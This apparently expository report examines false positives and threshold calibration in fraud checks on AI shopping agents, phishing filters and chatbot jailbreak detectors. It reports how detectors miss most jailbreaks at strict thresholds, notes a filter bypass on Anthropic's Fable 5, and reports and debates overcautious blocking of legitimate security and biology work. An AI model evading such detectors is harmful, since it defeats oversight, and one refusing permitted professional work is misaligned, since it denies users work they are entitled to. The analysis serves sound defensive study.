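A shared history can also cause new false alarms if it includes devices. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* describes how, when Stripe blocks a stolen card, it flags the internet address and device fingerprint across its network. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 97% of the sessions by Manus, an agent that runs in a data centre, had the same fingerprint. If one thief used Manus, that fingerprint would match nearly all of Manus's honest customers, so a payment company would need to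 treat such shared machines differently.

### How agents sign their requests

Another replacement lets agents identify themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, introduced a category called "signed agents". It already had a list of verified bots, which mostly do one job for the company that owns them. Signed agents act for individual users (Lee, *The age of agents*), and the first group included ChatGPT's agent. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on the same method. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol can also show the shop whether the agent intends to buy and whether the customer already has an account there.

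The method uses a pair of linked keys. The agent's developer keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a directory. The agent's software uses the private key to create a signature for each request, covering the address of the shop and the page it wants. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare checks the signature for the shop:

1. It finds the public key in the directory.
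2. It checks that the signature hasn't expired. In Cloudflare's example, a signature lasts an hour.
3. It checks that nobody has recently used the same one-time code, which prevents a thief from copying an old request.
4. It reads a tag that states whether the agent is browsing or paying.
5. It uses the public key to confirm that the matching private key created the signature.

A valid signature proves that whoever sent the request had the registered agent's private key and made the signature recently, for that page. In Visa's scheme, it also means that Visa vetted the agent before registering it. It doesn't prove that the person using the agent owns the card or has honest intentions. Prosopo (2026), a company that sells bot detection, also notes that a signature doesn't show what a request is for. The request may also come from someone who stole the agent's credentials.

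A missing signature proves even less, because an honest customer may be using an agent that doesn't sign its requests. Wang and colleagues name four of their seven agents as examples, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Suppose half of the 400 honest agent orders in the invented shop are signed, and the shop flags only unsigned automated orders. It then flags 320 orders, 100 of them fraudulent, and precision rises from 19% to 31%. Precision would return to 83% only if every honest agent order were signed and thieves didn't switch to agents that sign.

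Developers also have little reason to make their agents identify themselves if websites use the information to block them. Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking settings in Cloudflare's free service and sent all seven agents to their test site. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it was probably blocked because it identified itself.

### Scoring malice separately from automation

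AI agents can declare themselves with signatures, or a shop can identify them from their behaviour, as the Munich models do. Either method creates a third class of visitor, so the shop can set separate rules for people, known agents and other automated visitors. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) reports that shops using the payment platform Spreedly can now approve, decline or further check agents' orders under their own rules.

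But a shop still has to find the fraudulent orders within each class. Stripe now scores payments on its checkout page by how likely it is that a malicious bot made them. Bakouch points out that authorised agents and malicious bots are both nonhuman buyers, so a score for automation alone could not separate them. A shop might use Stripe's score to stop bots from buying up a limited edition, or to flag rapid series of orders for review. Stripe's announcement gives no error rates for the score.

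Such a score needs examples of honest agents to learn from, which are scarce. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* warns that there is no baseline yet for normal agent behaviour and that the data behind current fraud models include no agent customers. FICO has an interest in this claim because it sells fraud detection software, but the claim is plausible because agents make few purchases and keep changing.

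### Conflicting reports about the risk

Stripe and Riskified seem to disagree about whether orders involving AI are riskier. Sadanani reports fraud rates "near zero" since Stripe launched its agent service with retailers such as Coach, Kate Spade and Ashley Furniture. Riskified's *Agentic AI* reports that visitors referred by language models were 2.3 times as risky as visitors from Google search at one large ticket seller, and 1.8 times as risky at one electronics shop. Ionescu (2025) gives the same figures in a September 2025 article presenting the views of Riskified's marketing chief. SecurityBrief UK reports that in Riskified's later data, for the third quarter of 2025, the risk was 1.1 to 1.7 times that of conventional search.

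Both reports could be right, because the two companies measured different things. Stripe's figure covers orders that agents placed through its own service, for retailers that chose to join. Stripe advises those retailers to begin with a few straightforward products, which may attract less fraud than their full range. Riskified's figures cover visitors who arrived from an AI tool, many of whom probably then shopped for themselves. Neither report shows how much fraud a shop should expect from an agent that arrives unannounced and operates its website.

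Stripe and Riskified both have a commercial interest in the answer, since Stripe wants shops to sell through agents and Riskified wants them to buy protection. Stripe gives no fraud rate and no comparison with the same retailers' ordinary orders, where fraud may also be close to zero. Riskified chose two shops as examples and does not explain how it measured risk. Even its highest figure, 2.3 times the risk for visitors from Google, would be a poor reason to decline an order. If 1% of orders from Google visitors were fraudulent, 2.3% of those from AI referrals would be, and almost 98% would be honest.

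### How many honest orders shops decline

Visa and Riskified both warn that fraud checks may reject legitimate agents, but neither gives a rate. An August 2026 audit by Billions Network, an agent security company, found that Target and some other retailers sometimes blocked shopping agents "by accident", according to the CNBC report that Slashdot quotes. *Retailers risk losing customers as AI shopping agents arrive* (Muscat, 2025) describes a test of 11 Australian retailers in which some sites did the same. These outside tests show that accidental blocking happens, but they don't count declined orders, and no independent figures show that it is widespread.

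Many shops block AI agents on purpose, so counting blocked agents would not show how often detectors make mistakes. Amazon keeps outside agents off its site, while Coach and Gap let them browse but not check out. Walmart accepts approved agents within limits that the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). When Amazon turns away an honest customer's agent, its detector has worked as intended, even though the customer can't buy through the agent.

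A shop could estimate its error rate by letting through a random few of the agent orders it would normally decline, then waiting to see which ones cardholders disputed. It would lose some money to fraud. It would also have to separate fraud from agents' mistakes, because a customer who receives the wrong television may dispute the payment even though nobody stole her card. Such mistakes may be common. In a Visa study from November 2026, also quoted by CNBC, 22 language models failed about 43% of their shopping tests, and in more than half of the failed tests the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements.

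## Phishing filters moved to a new organisation's mail

Researchers have measured a benign shift directly in phishing filters, whereas nobody outside the shops knows how often fraud checks reject honest customers' AI agents. Phishing is email that tricks people into revealing passwords, sending money or opening harmful files. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) set filters up on one collection of email and applied them to another. Labels in both collections showed which emails were phishing. Phishing emails are the harmful cases here, and legitimate emails are the harmless ones. The main tests left out ordinary spam.

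### From a budget to a threshold

To keep a phishing filter's false-positive rate to 1%, the operator runs the filter on a sample of legitimate emails not used in training and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them, or four in a sample of 400, score above it.

This simple method exceeds the budget about half the time, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found in simulations for *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. By chance, the sample's threshold is about as likely to be too low as too high. They recommend a higher threshold, which makes an overrun unlikely, but even the strictest choice, the highest score in the sample, requires enough emails. That threshold is too low only if every email in the sample happens to score below the level that a share α of all legitimate mail exceeds, where α is the budget. For n emails, the chance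 of this is (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep it below δ, the operator needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 1% budget and a 5% chance of exceeding it, n is 299.

The calculation assumes that the sample and the later mail come from the same population. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows that such a guarantee still holds when the proportions of the two classes change, as long as each class looks the same as before. The guarantee therefore covers a prevalence shift but not a benign shift, in which the harmless mail itself changes. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* that a filter can meet its false-positive budget on one harmless population and exceed it on another. This failure of calibration transfer also affects filters for harmful requests to chatbots. Hakim and colleagues measure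 it by the *budget overrun*, the actual false-positive rate divided by the budget.

### Why a hospital would borrow old mail

A hospital would do best to set the threshold using its own mail. But someone would have to read and label messages about patients and staff, and privacy rules make such mail hard to collect and share. Hakim and colleagues therefore studied an organisation that has no labelled mail and uses a public collection instead.

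A popular email dataset comes from SpamAssassin, a free spam filter. Its 6,047 messages date from around 2002, and the legitimate ones are public forum posts, newsletters and the compiler's own correspondence. Most of these are easy to distinguish from spam, partly because they often lack HTML, the code that gives an email its colours and layout. Only 250 resemble spam in formatting or wording. A hospital's appointment reminder, with a logo, a link and a request to confirm by tomorrow, has little in common with most of the legitimate mail in this dataset.

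SpamAssassin's *Corpus Policy* asks contributors to avoid legitimate mail more than 18 months old, because legitimate email changes over time. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) describes a SpamAssassin rule that treated any date from 2010 onwards as suspicious, so legitimate mail began to match it when the new year arrived. The developers had corrected the rule six months earlier, but the author's copy of the software still had the old version.

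### Twenty times the budget

Hakim and colleagues trained three filters on SpamAssassin's legitimate mail and a public collection of phishing emails. One filter used word frequencies, and the other two used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They set each filter's threshold for a 1% budget.

They then applied the filters to DataPhish 2025, which Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025) describe in *Constructing and Benchmarking*. The collection comes from personal and work inboxes, with some older public mail added, and isn't a sample of any hospital's mail. The version in this experiment contains 3,075 original emails, each with three rewordings by language models, so three-quarters of its legitimate mail is AI-reworded.

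The filters caught at least 98% of the phishing but also flagged 20% to 23% of the legitimate mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 it had planned for.

A more cautious operator would also have exceeded the budget. When the researchers set the threshold above all of the roughly 400 legitimate emails in the validation sample, the best of the three filters flagged 8.9% of the new legitimate mail. If the new mail had come from the same population as the sample, the formula gives less than a 2% chance that such a threshold would exceed the budget, so an unlucky sample is unlikely to explain the excess.

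### Isolating the cause

The filters still ranked the new mail well. A randomly chosen phishing email scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one about 98% or 99% of the time. This suggests that the scores still contained most of the information needed to tell the two apart, and that the thresholds were set wrong for the new mail.

However, a filter can rank emails well overall and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. The researchers used the DataPhish labels, which a real operator would not have, to find the thresholds that gave exactly 1% false positives. At those thresholds, the three filters caught only 66% to 74% of the phishing. The same kinds of filter caught 86% to 94% at similar false-positive rates when trained on DataPhish itself. The comparison is rough because the first test excluded phishing that nearly duplicated the older training emails, and such emails are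 probably easy to catch. Still, the move may have damaged the ranking somewhat. Hakim and colleagues are right to attribute the excess false alarms to calibration and not to ranking, but correcting the threshold would not have restored all of the filters' usefulness.

They also tested whether AI-written phishing was responsible. They trained filters on the human-written emails in DataPhish and tested them on the AI-written ones, using legitimate mail from the same collection for both training and testing. No filter flagged more than 1.2% of the legitimate mail. AI-written phishing could not have raised this rate anyway, because once a filter's threshold is fixed, the rate depends only on legitimate mail. But the test shows that the filters kept to their false-positive limit when the legitimate mail was familiar. The three trained filters caught about as much AI-written phishing as human-written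 phishing.

The most direct test kept the phishing the same and changed only the legitimate mail. The researchers moved filters between three collections: SpamAssassin; CEAS, a broad collection from 2008; and Ling-Spam, which comes from a single academic mailing list. In four of the six moves, even the better of the trained filters flagged between 7.6% and 58.4% of legitimate mail. All three collections are older than modern language models, so filters can flag this much legitimate mail even when AI hasn't reworded any of it.

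Both moves without an overrun started from CEAS, which suggests that variety in the borrowed mail helps. Variety alone is not enough, because thresholds set on CEAS still led to false-positive rates of around 10% on DataPhish.

A threshold can also fail when the kind of email a filter is meant to detect changes. In *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026) trained filters to distinguish AI-written phishing from human-written phishing, then tested them on emails from a different AI model. The filters still ranked the emails well, but their F1 score fell by 28 percentage points on average. Resetting the threshold with a labelled sample of the new emails reduced the drop to 4 points.

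### Scoring by resemblance to known phishing

Borrowed legitimate mail can distort the scores of one of the three trained filters. This filter scores an email by taking its average similarity to known phishing and subtracting its average similarity to known legitimate mail. Suppose an old forum post has a similarity of 0.50 to phishing and 0.70 to the borrowed legitimate mail, so it scores −0.20. A hospital reminder has the same similarity to phishing but a similarity of only 0.45 to the borrowed mail, so it scores 0.05. The reminder scores higher only because the borrowed collection contains little mail like it.

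CyberCane, the filter that Hakim and colleagues propose, leaves out the subtraction. It processes an email in five steps:

1. Fixed rules look for signs such as a disguised link or a request for a password, and return "benign", "needs review" or "phishing".
2. The software removes names, phone numbers and other personal details.
3. An embedding model turns the remaining text into a list of numbers.
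4. The software compares this list with those of known phishing emails and finds the three most similar.
5. It combines these similarities with the result of the rules to produce a risk score, and flags the email if the score exceeds the threshold.

If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three similarities, from highest to lowest, the resemblance to known phishing is

n = 0.65 × s₁ + 0.35 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

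and the risk score is

r = the larger of n and (0.7 × n + 0.3 × p)

where p is 0 for "benign", 0.6 for "needs review" and 1 for "phishing". The software limits r to the range from 0 to 1. The rules can raise the score but never lower it, and a verdict of "phishing" from the rules flags the email whatever its score.

For example, similarities of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.71 average 0.75, so n is 0.78. If the rules return "needs review", the second expression is 0.73 and the score stays at 0.78.

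The hospital still uses borrowed legitimate emails to set the threshold. For a 1% false-alarm limit, the threshold is the score that 1% of those emails exceed. The score itself doesn't depend on legitimate mail, so an email gets the same score whichever collection the hospital borrows. Hakim and colleagues expected this scoring method to transfer better because one phishing campaign reaches many organisations, while legitimate mail differs from one organisation to the next.

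With its threshold set on SpamAssassin, CyberCane flagged 5.4% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish and caught 86.4% of the phishing. Its false-positive rate was about a quarter of the trained filters' rate, but still more than five times the budget. A version that used word frequencies instead of embeddings had a similar false-positive rate, 4.5%, so the improvement came from leaving legitimate mail out of the score. Embeddings mattered more for catching phishing. In the separate test on AI-written phishing, CyberCane caught 88% and the word-frequency version only 27%.

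CyberCane's advantage came from where its threshold fell. At an actual false-positive rate of 5%, both CyberCane and the embedding filter (a trained filter that applies logistic regression to embeddings) would have caught between 86% and 87% of the phishing.

The borrowed collection still made a large difference:

| Collection used to set the threshold | Embedding filter, false-positive rate | CyberCane, false-positive rate | CyberCane, sensitivity |
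|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 20.2% | 5.4% | 86.4% |
| CEAS | 10.6% | 1.4% | 78.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 93.6% | 26.9% | 94.7% |

Messages from an academic mailing list look so little like phishing that they put the threshold far too low for ordinary mail.

A later variant also scores each stretch of about 500 characters separately and uses the highest result. This reduced the false-positive rates to 2.7%, 1.2% and 9.9%, but lowered sensitivity by one to six points. It also makes a simple evasion harder. When the researchers added an equal length of legitimate text to each phishing email, the original version's sensitivity fell from 86% to 52% with the SpamAssassin threshold, while the variant caught 72%.

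A filter that scores emails by their resemblance to known phishing can look better than it is if its index contains near-copies of the test emails. In an earlier version of the study, 96% of the test emails had a rewording of the same original in the training data. Sensitivity was 99.7% for those emails and 82% for the rest. The later tests had no such overlaps, but the phishing in DataPhish still consists largely of paraphrases, and a wholly new kind of attack would be harder to catch.

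### Missed phishing and the language-model alternative

The figures below are for a hypothetical hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails and 200 phishing emails a day. The error rates were measured on DataPhish. The thresholds come from SpamAssassin, except in the last two rows.

| Filter | False alarms | Phishing missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding filter | 2,020 | 1 | 9% |
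| CyberCane | 540 | 27 | 24% |
| CyberCane, scored in segments | 270 | 36 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b (language model) | 70 | 87 | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (language model), fixed cut-off | 20 | 33 | 89% |
| Embedding filter trained on DataPhish | 160 | 13 | 54% |

CyberCane raises 1,480 fewer false alarms a day than the embedding filter but lets through 26 more phishing emails. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* reports a median click rate of 16.7% for simulated phishing at six institutions. At that rate, staff would click on four or five of the 27 phishing emails that CyberCane misses each day. False alarms can also do harm, for instance by delaying an appointment reminder or a prescription notice. Which filter is better depends on how the hospital weighs these harms and on whether anyone could check 2,000 false alarms a day.

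The language models were prompted to estimate the probability that each email was phishing. They did not learn from the borrowed mail, which probably explains why they stayed within the limit on false alarms. Llama raised far fewer false alarms than CyberCane but missed slightly more phishing emails, 33 a day compared with 27. If both had flagged exactly 1% of legitimate mail, Llama would have caught 84% of the phishing and CyberCane between 71% and 73%.

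Hakim and colleagues favour CyberCane for its speed, cost and privacy. Llama took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.33 seconds for the version of CyberCane in the table. But Llama cost $64 per million emails, or about 65 cents a day for this hospital, so cost is a weak objection to using it.

Using an outside service to run the language model raises a privacy problem, because the service has to receive the text of every email. The researchers removed personal details first, but their software missed about a fifth of the names they had planted without an obvious cue such as "My name is". CyberCane can run entirely on the hospital's own computers. With the local embedding model they tested, though, it caught only 61% of the phishing, at a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Llama's weights are public, so a hospital with suitable hardware could also run it privately.

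### Correcting the threshold without labels

The researchers tested a correction for hospitals that have plenty of unlabelled mail but no labelled mail. It assumes that the filter's scores for this mail form two overlapping bell curves. It treats the lower curve as legitimate mail and sets the threshold so that 1% of that curve lies above it.

On DataPhish, this brought CyberCane's false-positive rate down to 0.3%, but its sensitivity fell to 62%. After the same correction, the best filter trained on SpamAssassin still flagged 5% of legitimate mail, and the best one trained on CEAS flagged 8.3%. The correction worked much better for the trained filters in moves between older collections, where their best false-positive rates were between 0.2% and 3.4%. CyberCane had no advantage there, with rates between 1.7% and 3.9%.

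The researchers also gave each filter the true share of phishing in the unlabelled mail. CyberCane's false-positive rate was then 7% to 8%. The share doesn't identify which high-scoring emails are legitimate.

The correction takes little effort, and Hakim and colleagues recommend it for any filter. But an operator can't tell from unlabelled mail alone whether the two curves correspond to phishing and legitimate mail. As with any class-conditional shift, finding out requires either an assumption or labels.

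### When the hospital has labelled mail of its own

The ordinary filters are the better choice when there is labelled mail from the population they will screen. After training and calibration on DataPhish, the embedding filter caught 93.6% of the phishing with 1.6% false positives, while CyberCane caught 87.0% with 1.4%.

Resetting the threshold may take less labelling than the privacy problem suggests. Under the earlier formula, 299 legitimate emails are enough to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence. If 2% of the hospital's mail is phishing, a random audit sample of about 305 emails would contain about that many, though someone would still need permission to read them.

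However, a sample this small requires a strict threshold. Setting it at the highest of 299 scores would flag only about 0.3% of legitimate mail on average. Even when 0.5% of legitimate mail was flagged, the embedding filter trained on old mail caught only 49% of the phishing in DataPhish. With a larger sample, the hospital could set a threshold closer to the budget, and with enough labelled mail of both kinds it could retrain the filter. For organisations with only a few labelled emails, Kalan and colleagues propose a method that combines them with borrowed ones. In theory, it performs about as well as using the local emails alone when the borrowed mail is unhelpful, and better when the two are similar.

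## Filters for harmful requests to chatbots

Companies that run chatbots screen requests with a program that scores each one. If the score passes a threshold, the company may refuse the request, send it to a weaker model or restrict the user's account. As with hospital email, a threshold set on one collection of harmless requests can fail on another. Chatbots also have users whose ordinary work looks like an attack. A security engineer who asks for code that breaks into a server may be testing her own employer's defences.

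### What the filters read

Some filters read only the text of a request, while others read the model's internal activity. Before a language model produces its first word, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. Some of these numbers reflect what the prompt means, so reading them could help against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. Even if an attacker disguises the wording of a request, the numbers may still show what it asks for.

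Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors of this kind on four small open models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna:

- A linear probe multiplies the numbers from one layer by fixed weights and adds up the results, as the original Epic Sepsis Model does with a patient's features.
- GradSafe calculates how the model's internal settings would have to change to favour a compliant answer, and compares the result with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
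- HiddenDetect measures activity associated with refusing a request.
- MTK, the main detector in the study, compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts.

At each layer, MTK sorts the reference prompts by how similar they are to the new one. It then finds the average position of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1) / 2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / k

where mⱼ is the number of harmful prompts ahead of the j-th nearest harmless one. For example, if k is 3 and the nearest harmless prompts are in positions 1, 3 and 5, the values of m are 0, 1 and 2, and r is 3. MTK flags a prompt if its values of r across the layers are unusual for a harmless prompt. It therefore measures how unusual a prompt is, which isn't quite the same as how harmful it is.

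For comparison, the researchers included a detector that uses only the text. It measures perplexity, or how improbable the wording is according to a language model.

### Testing the thresholds on real users' prompts

The researchers set each threshold so that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, scored above it. They applied the detectors to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. If the thresholds had worked the same way on the new prompts, every figure in this table would be close to 5%.

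| Harmless real prompts flagged | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity (text only) | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The researchers estimated that setting a threshold with only 200 prompts could, through bad luck alone, produce a rate of up to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 figures are higher. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 pairs of detector and model exceeded the budget. The WildChat result is a little less certain because software, not people, decided which prompts were harmless, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

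The overruns came mainly from the difference between curated and real prompts, which is a benign shift. The small calibration sample doesn't explain them, because MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts when its threshold was reset with equally small samples from ToxicChat than it did with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also transferred more reliably between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them.

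Some of MTK's harmless reference prompts and some of the linear probe's training examples also came from Dolly. This may have made other Dolly prompts look especially harmless, much as borrowed legitimate mail distorted one of the phishing filters. It can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector has no reference prompts and still flagged at least 12% of real prompts. Real users make typos and paste in fragments of code, which could make their prompts less predictable than curated instructions.

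### The cost of resetting the threshold

Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false positives back close to 5%, but the detectors then missed many more jailbreaks. The researchers measured this on twelve types of attack and averaged the results, giving each type equal weight. For MTK on Llama-2, the likelihood ratios in the last column follow from the published rates:

| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught | Likelihood ratio |
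|---|---|---|---|
| Set on curated prompts, 5% budget | 23.6% | 96.5% | 4.1 |
| Set on real prompts, 5% budget | 5.4% | 57.0% | 11 |
| Set on real prompts, 1% budget | 1.4% | 12.5% | 9 |

If a chatbot receives 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, resetting the threshold to the 5% budget avoids about 18,200 false flags and misses about 40 more attacks, or roughly 460 false flags avoided per extra miss. Tightening the budget to 1% avoids another 4,000 false flags but misses 45 more attacks, or only about 90 false flags avoided per extra miss. There is also no sign that the stricter budget makes a flag stronger evidence of an attack, although the exact strength is uncertain because the 1.4% represents only seven of 500 prompts.

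Other detectors also lost sensitivity. GradSafe's detection on Mistral fell from 75% to 35% when the researchers replaced the curated threshold with one set on real prompts. At the 1% budget, the highest detection rate for any internal detector on any model was 41.6%. The high detection rates at the curated thresholds had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than the budget allowed.

Resetting a threshold can cause far fewer missed detections than this. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a prompt contains them. The detector measures how often a large model accepts words drafted by a smaller one. For normal prompts, the average acceptance rate ranges from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for maths problems, so a threshold set on one kind of prompt can be wrong for another. But the average rate for prompts with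 a trigger is far below this range, so an operator should be able to correct the threshold and still detect most prompts that contain one.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document for an AI system to read. One detector scored some harmless documents so high that keeping false positives to 1% required the highest possible threshold. At that threshold, the detector missed 98% of attacks in one test and 99% in another, even though the threshold had been set on the right kind of document.

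### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

Research on these detectors often reports the *AUROC*, the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. MTK had a high average AUROC on Llama-2, 0.935, but caught only 12.5% of attacks at the 1% budget.

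The two figures are compatible because the AUROC covers every possible false-positive rate, including 50% or 90%, which no chatbot company would accept. If the limit is 1%, only the lowest hundredth of that range matters. A detector that caught no harmful requests at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Suppose every attack of some type receives the same score, and 6% of harmless prompts score higher. Each attack outscores 94% of harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts must be above the attacks' score, so the detector misses every attack. If the operator accepts a 7% false-positive rate, the detector catches them all.

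One type of attack on Llama-2 came close to this. Its AUROC was 0.942, but MTK caught only 11% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%, a difference of 11 prompts in the test set of 500. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves with the same spread, MTK would have caught about 72% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate with the same AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting sensitivity for each type of attack at a stated false-positive rate, with the AUROC only as a supplement.

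Replacing 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with examples resembling this type of attack raised detection of the type on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven types fell by two to six percentage points. On Mistral, the same change worsened detection of both the type it was meant to help and the others. An operator who adds examples of a missed attack therefore has to test all the other types again.

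These percentages probably don't describe commercial chatbots, which use much larger models and their own filters. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because it used published jailbreaks and no attacker adapted to the detectors. But a missed jailbreak doesn't always cause harm. The researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only three contained harmful content that somebody could act on.

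### When defenders ask for exploits

Security professionals routinely look for flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. They do this to check whether an attacker could get in or whether a repair has worked. Requests for exploits may be rare among harmless requests from the general public but common among harmless requests from a security team. If more security teams start using a chatbot, harmless requests for exploits become more common even though nobody's habits have changed, as in Fawcett and Flach's example of phone customers.

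Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk "dual use" (work that could help attackers or defenders), low-risk dual use, and benign uses. Ransomware is prohibited, and ordinary debugging is benign. The high-risk category includes penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to try to break into its systems. Anthropic acknowledges that professionals do such work every day and that it differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission.

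A filter can't reliably determine from a request whether the user has permission, because an attacker can make the same request in the same words and claim to have permission. The model's internal activity doesn't reveal this either. Similarly, in Robodebt, honest and dishonest workers could have identical annual pay records, and telling them apart required outside evidence.

OpenAI gives an example of a defensive request that its standard service flags. A user asks GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw so they can test, in an authorised setting, whether a repair has worked. The service warns of a possible cybersecurity risk and directs the user to a programme for vetted professionals.

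### The case for strict filters

The main argument for accepting many false alarms is that a missed attack could do far more harm than blocking a harmless request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. At that speed, an attacker could have a working exploit before many users have installed the fix.

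Let p be the chance that a flagged request is harmful. Blocking it is worthwhile when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

Suppose a wrong block costs a user $5 of time and blocking a real attack prevents $50,000 of damage on average (both figures are invented). Blocking is then worthwhile if at least one in about 10,000 flagged requests is harmful. Low precision alone therefore does not prove that a filter is too strict.

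Anthropic applied this reasoning openly when it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits what a minor jailbreak can achieve, because a request that only just gets past the filter is likely to be fairly harmless. The company took a similar approach to biology, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

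A wrong block also does less harm when the user still gets an answer. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model.

The argument depends heavily on how much harm a block prevents, which depends on what an attacker can get elsewhere. In the invented example, if other models would give nearly the same help and a block prevents only $50 of damage, blocking is worthwhile only when at least 1 in 11 flagged requests is harmful. Whether other models would give nearly the same help was a central question in a dispute over Fable 5. Three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filter and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

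Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. According to CyberScoop, dozens of security experts similarly wrote in an open letter that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter opposed the export controls, but its argument also weakens the case for a filter that blocks requests other models would answer.

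Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more often.

### Complaints from legitimate users

TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported that security researchers had begun complaining within a day of the release. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report in Ukrainian. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security research team wrote that Fable refused anything loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at a start-up, said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker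 model. But he thought starting with strict limits and relaxing them was better than accidentally letting attackers through.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted by Willison (2026), objected to treating Amazon's prompts as a way around the safeguards. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and she argued that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at fixing bugs. Her objection is stronger than a complaint about a badly set threshold, because it implies that even a perfect reading of the request would not separate defensive from harmful uses.

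Users of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, have made similar complaints. Vaughan (2026) lists reports of blocks on routine system administration, maintenance of a user's own code and authorised defensive work, and finds that the blocks disproportionately affect security and infrastructure specialists. Such reports show that wrong blocks happen and what kind of work they interrupt, but not how often they happen, because people seldom report requests that weren't blocked.

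seconds0, a website that published a small test of Fable 5 in June, offers an actual count. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model, and the filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. This is good evidence that the early biology filter was very broad, but exam questions are not a random sample of what people ask, so the 36% is not the false-positive rate in real use.

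### What the companies have published about false flags

OpenAI warned in February 2026 that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still says that the filters may occasionally flag legitimate work, but that the company expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic. Even if that is right, the filters could flag a large share of defenders' work. If security work made up 2% of requests and the filters flagged a quarter of it, those flags would affect only 0.5% of all traffic.

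Anthropic has published more figures, all of them reductions from an earlier level:

| Date (2026) | Change | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| August | About 85% fewer | Biology requests moved to a weaker model, Fable 5 |
| September | About 60% fewer | Security interventions per session in its coding tool, Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 |
| November | About 55% fewer | All blocks in early tests, Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1 |

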